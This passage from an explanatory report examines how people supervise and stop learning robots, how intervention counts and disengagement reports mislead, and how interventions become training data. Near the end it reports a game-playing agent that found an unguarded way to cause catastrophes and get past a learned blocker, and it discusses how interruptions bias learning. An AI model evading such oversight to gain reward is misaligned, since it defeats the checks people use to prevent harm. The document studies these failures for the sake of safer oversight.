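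Real supervisors don't look at robots in a fixed order either. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) summarizes earlier research on what draws people's attention: how much something stands out, how likely they think an event is, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort looking takes. A supervisor might therefore give every other look to the robot they consider most dangerous. With four robots and the same timings, the chance of looking in time rises to 75% for that robot and falls to 25% for each of the others. The average is still 37.5%, so this strategy helps only if the supervisor picks the right robot.

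### Software that directs the supervisor's attention

Fleet-learning methods are designed to automate that choice. In HG-DAgger, an older method, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over, and the policy learns from the corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a version for several robots. In *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, Hoque (2024) instead has the robot's software decide when to call for help, so nobody has to watch continuously. Hoque aims for fleets with at least ten times as many robots as people.

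*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score and updates it at every time step. A person resetting a robot finishes the reset, and a person steering one stays with it for a minimum period. Anyone who is free goes to the unattended robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available.

Their main version ranks robots in this order:

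1. Robots already in a fault state, such as a humanoid that has fallen over, because they can do nothing until someone resets them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain what to do, because a demonstration there teaches the policy most.
3. Robots at high risk of a fault.

Early in training, the software ignores the fallen robots and sends people to demonstrate the task instead. These priorities make sense for learning but would be poor for protecting people, because a robot lying harmlessly on the floor could get attention before one that is about to hit someone.

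Several neural networks, each trained on part of the data, propose a movement, and the uncertainty score measures how much their proposals differ. If they all confidently propose the same dangerous movement, the score stays low. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a bad measure of need can be worse than attending to the robots in turn. Their example is a score based on lack of progress, which keeps sending the supervisor back to a robot with a broken wheel.

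Hoque and colleagues compare methods by return on human effort:

ROHE = (*M*/*N*) × total reward/(1 + total human time)

*M* is the number of people, *N* is the number of robots, and the reward measures how well the robots do their tasks. The researchers mention reducing faults as a possible goal for safety-critical settings, but they chose this one instead. A method that lets more robots fall can therefore score higher if it saves enough human time.

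The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated robots at a time, with tasks that included walking and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it with. In a physical experiment, two people remotely helped four robot arms push blocks. These results show that the choice of which robot to help matters a great deal, but they don't show how often a person would stop a sudden movement. The paper's formal model also assumes that a person assigned to a robot starts helping immediately, with no reaction time.

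Hoque and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Swamy and colleagues. It learned a person's priorities while the person supervised four robots, then used those priorities to help the person supervise twelve. Hoque and colleagues caution that even a small fleet can be hard for one person to monitor and control.

Research in 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the person. In three experiments, Perkins (2025, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*) found that team size depends not only on the robots' autonomy but also on how well people match their attention to what the robots can do. Commanding robots in groups allows larger teams but makes it harder for the operator to observe and direct each robot. For a supervisor with an off switch, this difficulty could outweigh the benefit of extra robots.

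In *Attune*, participants watched video of two robots working on separate tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Afterwards, they explained why they had switched between views. Zhou and colleagues found that gaze patterns varied between people and between scenes. They want designers to use these patterns to adjust the robots' behaviour, so that a robot doing something harmless doesn't distract the operator from one doing something risky. Participants gave their reasons from memory, and most fleet supervisors watch more than two robots.

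*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that share one person's attention and can keep working, or look for the answer themselves, while they wait. This model suits a robot that is unsure which cup to pick up, but not one that is already moving towards somebody, because the danger grows while it waits. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warned in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that turning to a high-priority task too late can be catastrophic when time is short.

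### Line of sight or a remote screen

A supervisor in the room can see the robots and the people around them, hear the motors and reach a wired emergency stop. But furniture or another robot can block the view, and some robots in a large room may be too far away to see clearly. A remote supervisor depends on cameras and can't pull a trapped person free, but is out of the robots' reach and can work from anywhere, which is why Hoque considers remote supervision important for large fleets. *HELP* combines the two, using a floor operator and a remote teleoperator.

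Zhou and colleagues distinguish remote operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. Responding to alerts lets one person cover more robots, but that person may not notice a danger the software doesn't recognize.

A supervisor who watches continuously can have more views to check than robots. *Attune* shows each robot from the ceiling, from its head and from its gripper, so four robots would need twelve views. If a danger were visible in only one view, the supervisor would have a 12.5% chance of looking at it in time, using the earlier timings. This is a third of the chance when watching four robots directly.

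Network delay shortens *w* twice, because the picture arrives late and the stop signal takes time to travel back. If the two delays add up to 0.4 seconds, the chance in the four-robot example falls from 37.5% to 32.5%. Even when the supervisor is looking at the right robot, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 40 centimetres further because of the delay. Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delay to neglect and point to methods developed for slow connections, such as having robots protect themselves from obstacles.

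Hoque describes Reach, a prototype robot workstation that people can control over the internet at ten updates a second. That rate doesn't determine the delay, because a connection could deliver ten pictures a second and still show each one half a second late.

A lost connection, one of the typical faults in the 96-robot fleet, is worse than a slow one because a stop command never arrives. Engineers can guard against this by having the control station send a regular signal and making the robot stop when the signal disappears, on the same principle as an enabling device. A shorter timeout reduces how far the robot travels before it reacts but causes more needless stops on an unreliable network. The robot must also be able to reach a safe state by itself.

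### The lawsuit against Tesla

A lawsuit reported in July 2026 concerns how many supervisors one manager oversaw. Javier Medrano managed the Houston fleet that tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving software until Tesla dismissed him on 1 May 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, the complaint alleges that Tesla increased his load from 15 vehicles and operators to 38, across three shifts that ran around the clock. It also alleges that Tesla's limit was 15 operators per manager.

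Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports that the operators rode in the cars, so the alleged ratio of 38 to 1 doesn't mean that one person watched 38 cars. Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, calls them remote operators, but The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* describes them as drivers. It says they deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened at the last possible moment to produce training data. This would leave a tired driver very little time to recover from a slow reaction, and the complaint alleges that test drivers worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week.

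Medrano's duties included reviewing camera footage, riding along each week and investigating incidents. An overloaded manager could weaken a real safeguard even with a supervisor in every car, as at Uber, where footage reviews were rare.

The complaint's main example is a collision at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. Medrano says he was so short of sleep that he took the operator's call while still asleep and gave her unsafe guidance. She stayed at the scene for about an hour, and an allegedly impaired stranger approached her there. Electrek writes that the test car hit a member of the public, but Kenney writes that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. If Kenney's account is right, the collision is weak evidence that the operator had been supervising badly.

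These allegations come from a dismissed employee who is representing himself and seeking reinstatement and damages. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment and, according to The Next Web, had not commented publicly. The complaint says the director of Tesla's Autopilot programme blamed Medrano for not delegating. Medrano says Tesla then promoted one of his subordinates into the job and brought in two more team leaders from Dallas. If true, this supports his claim that the job was too big for one person, but doesn't show that the cars were unsafe. Kenney reported that the court had scheduled a pretrial conference for 19 November 2026.

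## What a count of interventions measures

How often the supervisor stepped in is the easiest thing to measure after a supervised trial. This count depends on the supervisor as well as the robot, and it leaves out every danger that nobody noticed. A falling count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is becoming safer, though people often take it that way.

### Needed stops, other stops and missed dangers

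A log of interventions often mixes three kinds of stop:

- A needed stop interrupts a movement that would have hurt somebody.
- A precautionary stop interrupts a movement that looked alarming but would have ended harmlessly.
- A stop to protect equipment or save time interrupts a movement that threatened only a gripper, a cup or the schedule.

A count of interventions leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. If an arm passes a few centimetres behind someone's head on its way to a cup and nobody sees it, the log shows a successful episode.

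Supervisors often can't tell, even afterwards, whether a stop was needed or only precautionary, because they never see what the robot would have done otherwise. In the dance workshop, the arm stopped close to the dancer's thigh, and the video can't show whether it would have hit them.

An invented example shows how much the supervisor's caution matters. Suppose two supervisors each watch a robot for 1,000 episodes, during which it makes 10 dangerous movements and 100 harmless ones that look alarming. The supervisors are equally good at telling the two kinds apart (d′ is about 1.5), but one presses the button more readily.

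| | Cautious supervisor | Relaxed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed stops | 9 | 6 |
| Precautionary stops | 40 | 10 |
| Stops to protect equipment or save time | 10 | 10 |
| Interventions in the log | 59 | 26 |
| Dangerous movements missed | 1 | 4 |

The two robots behave identically, but the relaxed supervisor's robot seems more than twice as safe if judged by the logs alone. The people near it are actually in more danger. If the relaxed supervisor took over from the cautious one halfway through a trial, the intervention rate would fall by more than half, and the robot would appear to have improved even though its behavior had not changed.

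### How trust and expectations change the count

A supervisor's caution can also change from one episode to the next. In the grocery-shelf experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot had a 75% chance of success in hard trials, regardless of how much its supervisor trusted it. They used a model to estimate that people stepped in on 6% of hard trials when their trust was high and on 57% when it was low. The 57% estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 15 percentage points.

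Trust depended on what the robot had just done. In the model, a failure at an easy task turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a hard task. Later successes at easy tasks did not restore trust, so one early failure with an easy object could raise the intervention count for many episodes.

People stepped in on 18% of the hard trials the robot attempted by itself. The experiment's software decided at random whether each attempt would succeed, so about three-quarters of these interventions probably prevented a success. A laboratory that counted every intervention as a robot failure would be wrong about most of them.

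Supervisors also differ in how they picture the robot's abilities. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, start from the safe set, which contains every state from which a robot can still avoid an obstacle. A function V(*x*) is positive when state *x* is inside the safe set and negative when it is outside. Supervisors don't know V. They judge by a mental version, S(*x*), which depends on how sharply they think the robot can turn, and they intervene when:

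S(*x*) ≤ μ + *w*

Here μ is the supervisor's safety margin and *w* is random variation in their judgement. If the supervisor intervenes while V(*x*) is still positive, the robot could have avoided the obstacle without help.

In the experiment, volunteers first watched a simulated vehicle drive towards an obstacle and chose when to step in. In 397 of 440 cases, the vehicle still had room to turn away when they did. The volunteers then supervised teams of vehicles that each had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. They could remove an obstacle if they thought a vehicle hadn't detected it. Removing one lost them points, but a crash lost them twice as many.

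The researchers varied only how early the vehicles turned away from obstacles they had detected. When the vehicles turned at the last safe moment, people removed an obstacle needlessly 12.5 times per trial on average. When the vehicles turned earlier and stayed well clear, the average fell to 4.7, although the vehicles failed to detect obstacles just as often. A laboratory could lower its intervention count in the same way, by making a robot's movements easier to interpret without improving its perception.

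We can learn little from the experiment about supervisors who step in too late, because McPherson and colleagues excluded volunteers whose choices implied that the vehicles could turn more sharply than they really could. Such people are the most likely to miss a danger.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant that the car left automated mode because its technology had failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies also had to report the cause of each disengagement, the type of road, who or what started it, and each car's monthly mileage.

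The last reports under these rules cover more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. It is tempting to divide each company's miles by its disengagements and rank the results. However, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies." (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

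Each company had to judge whether safety had required a takeover, and its test drivers could be cautious or relaxed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every exit from automated mode as a disengagement and reports that only a tiny fraction happen for safety reasons. A company could report nearly all of its takeovers or almost none, depending on which ones it decided were needed for safety.

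The companies also drove in different places, and a mile of crowded city streets tests a car more than a mile of quiet suburb does. The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so a company's most successful cars might not appear in its statistics.

California at first planned to collect more detail. An abandoned draft from the California DMV (2026) would have required monthly reports on every takeover that a test driver considered appropriate, including the software version and the main cause. The industry objected that drivers often take over for routine reasons. The department agreed and wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety.

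California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April 2026. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, or in late August if they took effect on the day of the announcement. As well as crashes, companies must report every month:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the software from reliably doing its part of the driving
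- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone drives or retrieves them
- hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared
- miles driven in automated mode.

These duties also apply to commercial driving, except for the braking reports, which cover only testing. Companies must report a takeover after a system failure even if their simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

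The new rules exclude many precautionary takeovers, but may also exclude some needed ones. Suppose the software misjudges a cyclist once while otherwise working normally, and the test driver brakes in time. The company may decide that no system failure occurred, and the braking doesn't count because the driver did it. A takeover that prevented an injury could then be missing from both reports.

### Counterfactual simulation in Waymo's 2020 study

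Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened without each intervention. This brings a supervised trial closer to measuring the hazard rate, which is how often, per episode, the robot would cause harm if nobody stopped it. For cars, the equivalent is a rate per mile. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo used this method to study the company's automated cars around Phoenix, Arizona. In 2019, the cars drove 6.1 million miles with a test driver. Between January 2019 and September 2020, they drove another 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

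After a takeover, the analysis goes through four steps:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover into a simulator. It runs the version of the software that the car was using and works out where the car would have gone.
2. They check whether this path overlaps with the recorded movements of other road users at any moment. If it doesn't, the simulation predicts no contact.
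3. If the paths overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with a prediction of how that person would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because, without the takeover, people would have been responding to a different situation. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going. In the simulation, the car slows, and the vehicle behind, which repeats its recorded movement, appears to drive into it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked.

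The study found 47 contacts, including very light ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car:

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible minor injury, with an airbag going off in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Anything worse | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the simulation predicted they would have been worse without the takeover. Five of the eight airbag-level collisions, including the most severe, occurred only in simulation. A record of actual collisions alone would have made the software look safer than it was, because the test drivers prevented or softened many of the worst ones.

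A count of takeovers would have been misleading in the other direction. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. If this share applies to the same data, the 27 takeovers that prevented a predicted contact were among more than 27,000 in total.

#### How other road users would have reacted

The results depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would behave. Its models give each road user a response time and limits on how hard they can brake or swerve. Waymo based the models on recordings of human collisions and near-collisions, and made different versions for groups such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. For this study, each model produced a single response to a given situation, although real people vary and are sometimes distracted.

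In one case, Waymo assumed that the other driver would not react at all. That driver was coming the wrong way down a road late at night, and the researchers inferred that the person was heavily impaired or tired. In the simulation, Waymo's car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). If the other driver had noticed and swerved, there might have been no collision. Conversely, some of the takeovers with no predicted contact could have ended in a crash if another driver had been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error.

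Waymo also had an interest in the results, and its models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The simulations don't include collisions after the first impact. They start from takeovers, so they also leave out near misses in which the test driver did nothing.

Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. This matters more for deciding who was at fault than for judging what the test drivers contributed, since a takeover can prevent an injury no matter who caused the danger.

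#### What has changed since 2020

Schwall and colleagues suggest extending their method to predict a range of possible outcomes for each takeover, with probabilities, instead of a single outcome. But much of Waymo's driving no longer involves a test driver, so a simulation would have no driver's actions to undo. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total driving between 2023 and September 2025 at 61.5 million miles, about ten times the mileage in the 2020 study. It also reports that nearly half of California's latest test miles were driverless.

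Researchers can count driverless car crashes directly because companies must report them to the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. It received 927 reports in about a year up to June 2026. Counterfactual simulation still applies to supervised testing, including most robot trials.

### Replaying a robot arm or a humanoid

Each step would be harder for a robot arm. The simulation needs a starting point. A robot usually records its joint positions precisely, but it doesn't directly measure how heavy a cup is, how slippery it is or how firmly the gripper is holding it. Engineers would have to estimate these from video and force readings.

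The policy also needs camera images. After a test driver takes over, the car's sensors keep recording the road, and for a few seconds their view may be close to what they would have recorded if the software had kept driving. But a camera on a robot's wrist records an almost unchanging scene once the arm stops, so the simulator would have to generate the images it would have recorded if the arm had kept moving. Small errors in those images could change what the policy does next.

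Waymo's simulations could end at the first contact, but a robot arm touches things throughout its task. A cup slipping or a drawer sticking may determine whether the arm hits someone a second later. Engineers would also need to predict how people near the arm would react. To do this, a laboratory would need recordings of people avoiding robots, similar to the recordings of human collisions and near-collisions that Waymo could use.

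With a humanoid, engineers would have to simulate both what happens if the robot continues and what happens if it stops, because pressing the off switch might prevent the robot from hitting someone but cause it to fall on them.

When the supervisor presses the button, the software may already have the policy's next few movements in a queue. If the laboratory saves this queue, it can see where the arm was about to go without simulating the policy. Engineers can also repeat the episode with a dummy in the person's place, much as Thatcham Research did after the Tempe crash, although the policy may move differently the second time.

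For harder cases, a laboratory could follow Schwall and colleagues' suggestion and report probabilities. It might replay a stop 100 times with different weights, friction and human reactions. If the arm hits the person in 30 replays, the stop counts as 0.3 of a needed stop. Adding up these fractions over all stops gives an estimate of how many harmful contacts the supervisors prevented, but the estimate depends on the range of conditions the engineers choose.

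### A log that would make a trial informative

Most of the useful information doesn't require a simulator. A laboratory could collect it during the trial:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Episodes and hours of autonomous movement, how many had people within reach, and the supervision ratio |
| Versions | The robot, policy and safety software used in each episode |
| Stops | Who or what started each stop, the supervisor's reason at the time, and the kind of stop after review |
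| Response time | The time from the start of the unwanted movement to the press, and from the press to standstill |
| Near misses | Close calls that reviewers find on video, including in episodes that nobody stopped |
| Planted faults | When each one occurred, what it looked like, and whether the supervisor caught it in time |

Exposure matters because 1,000 episodes behind a barricade reveal little about the danger to people in a shared office. The software version matters because a policy that keeps learning may change its behavior during the day, and a daily average could hide a dangerous update. California's abandoned draft would have required the version number, but its final rule on system failures doesn't.

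Two other parts of the California DMV draft would suit a laboratory. The draft requires cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies to keep it for three years. A robot could save the same amount of data from before every stop, plus a few seconds from after it. Companies must also tell the department when they have no system failures to report, so that it can tell a month without failures from a month without records.

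Video review is the main way to find dangers that nobody noticed, but someone has to keep the footage and check it. According to the lawsuit, Figure AI had no system for tracking near misses. Reviewers should watch a random sample of all episodes, not only those with a stop. If each clip ends just before any intervention, they can judge the robot's movement without knowing what the supervisor decided.

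Planted faults show what share of dangers a supervisor catches. In the invented example, the cautious supervisor would catch about 18 of 20 planted faults, and the relaxed one about 12. Dividing each supervisor's needed stops by their catch rate gives the same number of dangerous movements for both logs: 9/0.9 = 10 for the cautious supervisor and 6/0.6 = 10 for the relaxed one.

Real results would be less exact, because 20 faults allow only a rough estimate and reviewers may disagree about which stops were needed. The planted faults must also be about as hard to notice as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the laboratory will overestimate the supervisor's catch rate and therefore underestimate how often the robot is dangerous.

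## What a robot learns from being stopped

Recordings of interventions can also become training data. If an arm swings towards somebody's face and the supervisor stops it 10 centimetres short, the recording shows an arm that moved and then stood still. A policy trained on this recording has no example of the harm the supervisor prevented.

The reward may not reflect the danger either. If it depends only on success, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, an arm that nearly hit someone scores the same as an arm that dropped a cup. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free learner, which doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or something similar. Supervisors try to prevent that first attempt, so the laboratory has to teach the robot in another way that the action is harmful.

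### Four uses of an intervention

| Use | What the laboratory does | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the episode | Deletes the recording | Nothing |
| Copy the correction | Trains the policy to imitate what the supervisor did after taking over | How to get out of a similar situation |
| Penalize the moments before | Gives the movements before the intervention a negative reward | That these movements tend to end in an intervention |
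| Train a blocker | Trains a second model to recognize actions the supervisor would stop | Possibly nothing, because the second model does the blocking |

Discarding stopped episodes is the simplest choice, but the policy then trains only on data in which nothing dangerous ever began. It also throws away useful data. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) compared five rules for choosing which episodes to delete when storage is limited to 500 episodes. Deleting those with the fewest interventions worked as well as keeping all the data, or better. The other four rules did worse, including one that deleted the episodes with the most interventions.

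### Copying the correction: HG-DAgger

A policy that has seen only good driving doesn't know what to do once it has drifted towards the edge of the road, so small errors grow. An older method, DAgger, dealt with this by letting the learning policy drive some of the time while a human expert supplied the right action for each situation. At every moment, a random draw decided whose action took effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the controls feel delayed, which spoils the expert's examples and can make training less safe. Their version lets the expert decide when to take over:

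1. The policy learns from ordinary demonstrations.
2. It drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert thinks the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take control, steer it back to safety and then hand control back.
4. The software adds only these recoveries to the training data.
5. The policy trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The final policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and a policy trained only on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The published rates imply that these two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and the researchers caution that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

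They also used the interventions to set a warning threshold. Like Fleet-DAgger's uncertainty score, the policy's "doubt" measured how much several neural networks disagreed. The threshold was the average doubt when the expert took over in the last quarter of the interventions. In simulation, the policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it.

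HG-DAgger needs a supervisor who can show the robot a better movement. An emergency stop only ends the bad one, so the robot has nothing to copy. Kelly and colleagues also say the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize and react to danger. Hoque describes software that generates 1,000 or more synthetic interventions from 10 human ones, but these are variations on dangers that someone noticed.

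### Weighting the moments before an intervention: Sirius

In Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built, an operator watches a robot arm continuously and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. Afterwards, the software sorts every recorded action into one of four classes and decides how much each class counts in training:

- **Interventions** make up half of the training weight, however rare they are.
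- **Pre-intervention actions**, the last 15 before each takeover, count for nothing.
- **Demonstrations** keep their original share.
- **Other robot actions** fill the remainder.

Each action's weight is its class's new share divided by its original share. If interventions are 10% of the recorded actions and their new share is 50%, each one counts five times. The policy then learns to imitate the weighted data, the robot collects more episodes with it, and the training repeats.

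The 15 excluded actions last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. If a supervisor takes three seconds to respond, the first second of the bad movement remains in the data as an example to imitate. A zero weight is also weaker than a penalty, because it keeps the policy from learning to copy a movement but doesn't teach it that the movement was bad.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), another method, RLIF, does give the robot a negative reward when an intervention starts, and it doesn't assume that the person's correction was good. In principle, it could therefore learn from a press of the stop button alone. But it would also penalize harmless movements that a cautious supervisor stopped.

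After three rounds, Sirius policies working alone had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm than the best earlier methods. Liu and colleagues ran 32 trials per method on each real task, with one operator supervising each task. The operator's share of the actions fell from round to round, but someone still had to watch constantly.

*ARMADA* (2025) added automatic failure detection so that people didn't have to watch every movement. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot's movements after a failure, so it had more room to improve.

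### Combining corrections with rewards: HIL-SERL

A policy that only imitates has little chance of doing better than the person it copies. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine corrections with the robot's own trial and error. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. People record 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a classifier learns to recognize success from camera images.
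2. The robot attempts the task. The supervisor can take over with a SpaceMouse at any time.
3. The software keeps demonstrations in one memory and the robot's attempts in another. Corrections go into both.
4. Each training step draws equally from the two memories and updates an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*.
5. The policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates, and the robot receives the new version while training continues.

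The update moves Q(*s*, *a*) towards this target:

*r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects a finished task and 0 otherwise. If a supervisor pulls the arm away from someone's hand and the robot then finishes the task, the episode still receives the full reward.

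The robots learned to flip an object in a pan, whip a block out of a Jenga tower and assemble parts of a computer, among other tasks. Nearly all the policies reached almost perfect success rates within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data, and finished 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues rely on a separate low-level controller for physical safety during contact tasks. The controller makes the arm yield on contact and limits the commands it receives.

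### Physical Intelligence's 2025 method

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied a related idea to a large general-purpose policy at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Their method, RECAP, has three steps, which they can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task, people label each episode a success or failure, and an expert may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to estimate how far the robot is from success.
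3. The software uses these estimates to mark actions as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on both kinds along with their marks, and the robot then asks it for the better kind.

The comparison in the third step is called the advantage. Suppose each time step subtracts one point from the score and the value function estimates that 100 steps remain. If the estimate is 120 after the robot has moved for 10 steps, the movement's advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30, and the software marks it as worse than expected. Unlike the zero weight in Sirius, this mark lets the policy learn from a bad movement without copying it.

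On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

The value function learns from what happened after each moment, including any help from the expert. If experts regularly rescue the robot from a certain position, the value function may overestimate how close a robot working alone is to success from there.

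### Progress in 2026, and what success rates leave out

Recent work tries to get more from each intervention or to reduce the need for people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, starting each from 20 demonstrations, and tested the finished policies with nobody intervening. In *UniIntervene++*, a software agent learns when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, while a person stays available as a safety backup. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that use interventions to improve large robot policies. It criticizes them for making reinforcement learning handle the whole task and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the cameras see.

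All these success rates measure how often the robot finished its task, not how often it would injure someone. A robot can put a gear on a shaft every time while its elbow passes close to the operator's head. Zhang and colleagues distinguish safety while a robot explores from safety when it later uses what it has learned. They also report that recordings of failures and near misses involving contact are scarce. Good supervisors contribute to this shortage by stopping the robot before contact.

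### Training a replacement for the supervisor: "Trial without Error"

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used three Atari video games to test whether software could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. They defined one outcome in each game as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

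For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. When the learning program chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalized the program. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues set it to block too much rather than too little.

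With oversight, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the final version of the Blocker cut deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't eliminate them.

An earlier version of the Blocker failed more seriously. Dying at the right moment let the Road Runner agent repeat part of the first level and score more points. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, in a corner of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

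They estimated the labour needed to train a Blocker as:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per observation and an average of one attempt every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a more complicated game, the researchers estimated at least a year.

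By this formula, a safer robot's supervisor is harder to replace, because the robot produces fewer examples of danger. Robots now learn some tasks in a few hours, so people spend less time watching them, but this may also leave fewer examples of catastrophes. The researchers suggested looking for catastrophes deliberately, for instance in simulation. They used only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and they could slow the game down, which a laboratory can't do with a falling cup or a person walking past.

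### What happens without the blocker

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether an agent stays safe after training with a blocker. In one experiment, a person first blocked all catastrophes. The agent then continued without blocking but received a large penalty for each catastrophe. It learned to avoid most of them, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

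In Pong, they also left the Blocker on and counted how often it had to act after long training. This showed how many catastrophes the agent would have attempted without it:

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, favouring better actions | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always its top choice | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, favouring better actions | No | 0.003 |
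| Always its top choice | No | 0 |

The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. An agent that rarely reaches the forbidden zone gets few reminders to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing one catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

A policy trained with a blocker may therefore not stay safe without one, especially if it keeps learning. Turning off learning helped a lot in Pong, where the danger was simple and always looked the same. A robot in an office will encounter people and objects it hasn't seen before. If nobody stops it, it may also move past the point where supervisors always intervened, into situations missing from its training data.

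### How interruptions can bias learning

An intervention can also teach a robot the wrong lesson. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. If these interrupted trips earn nothing, the average reward for going outside falls to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

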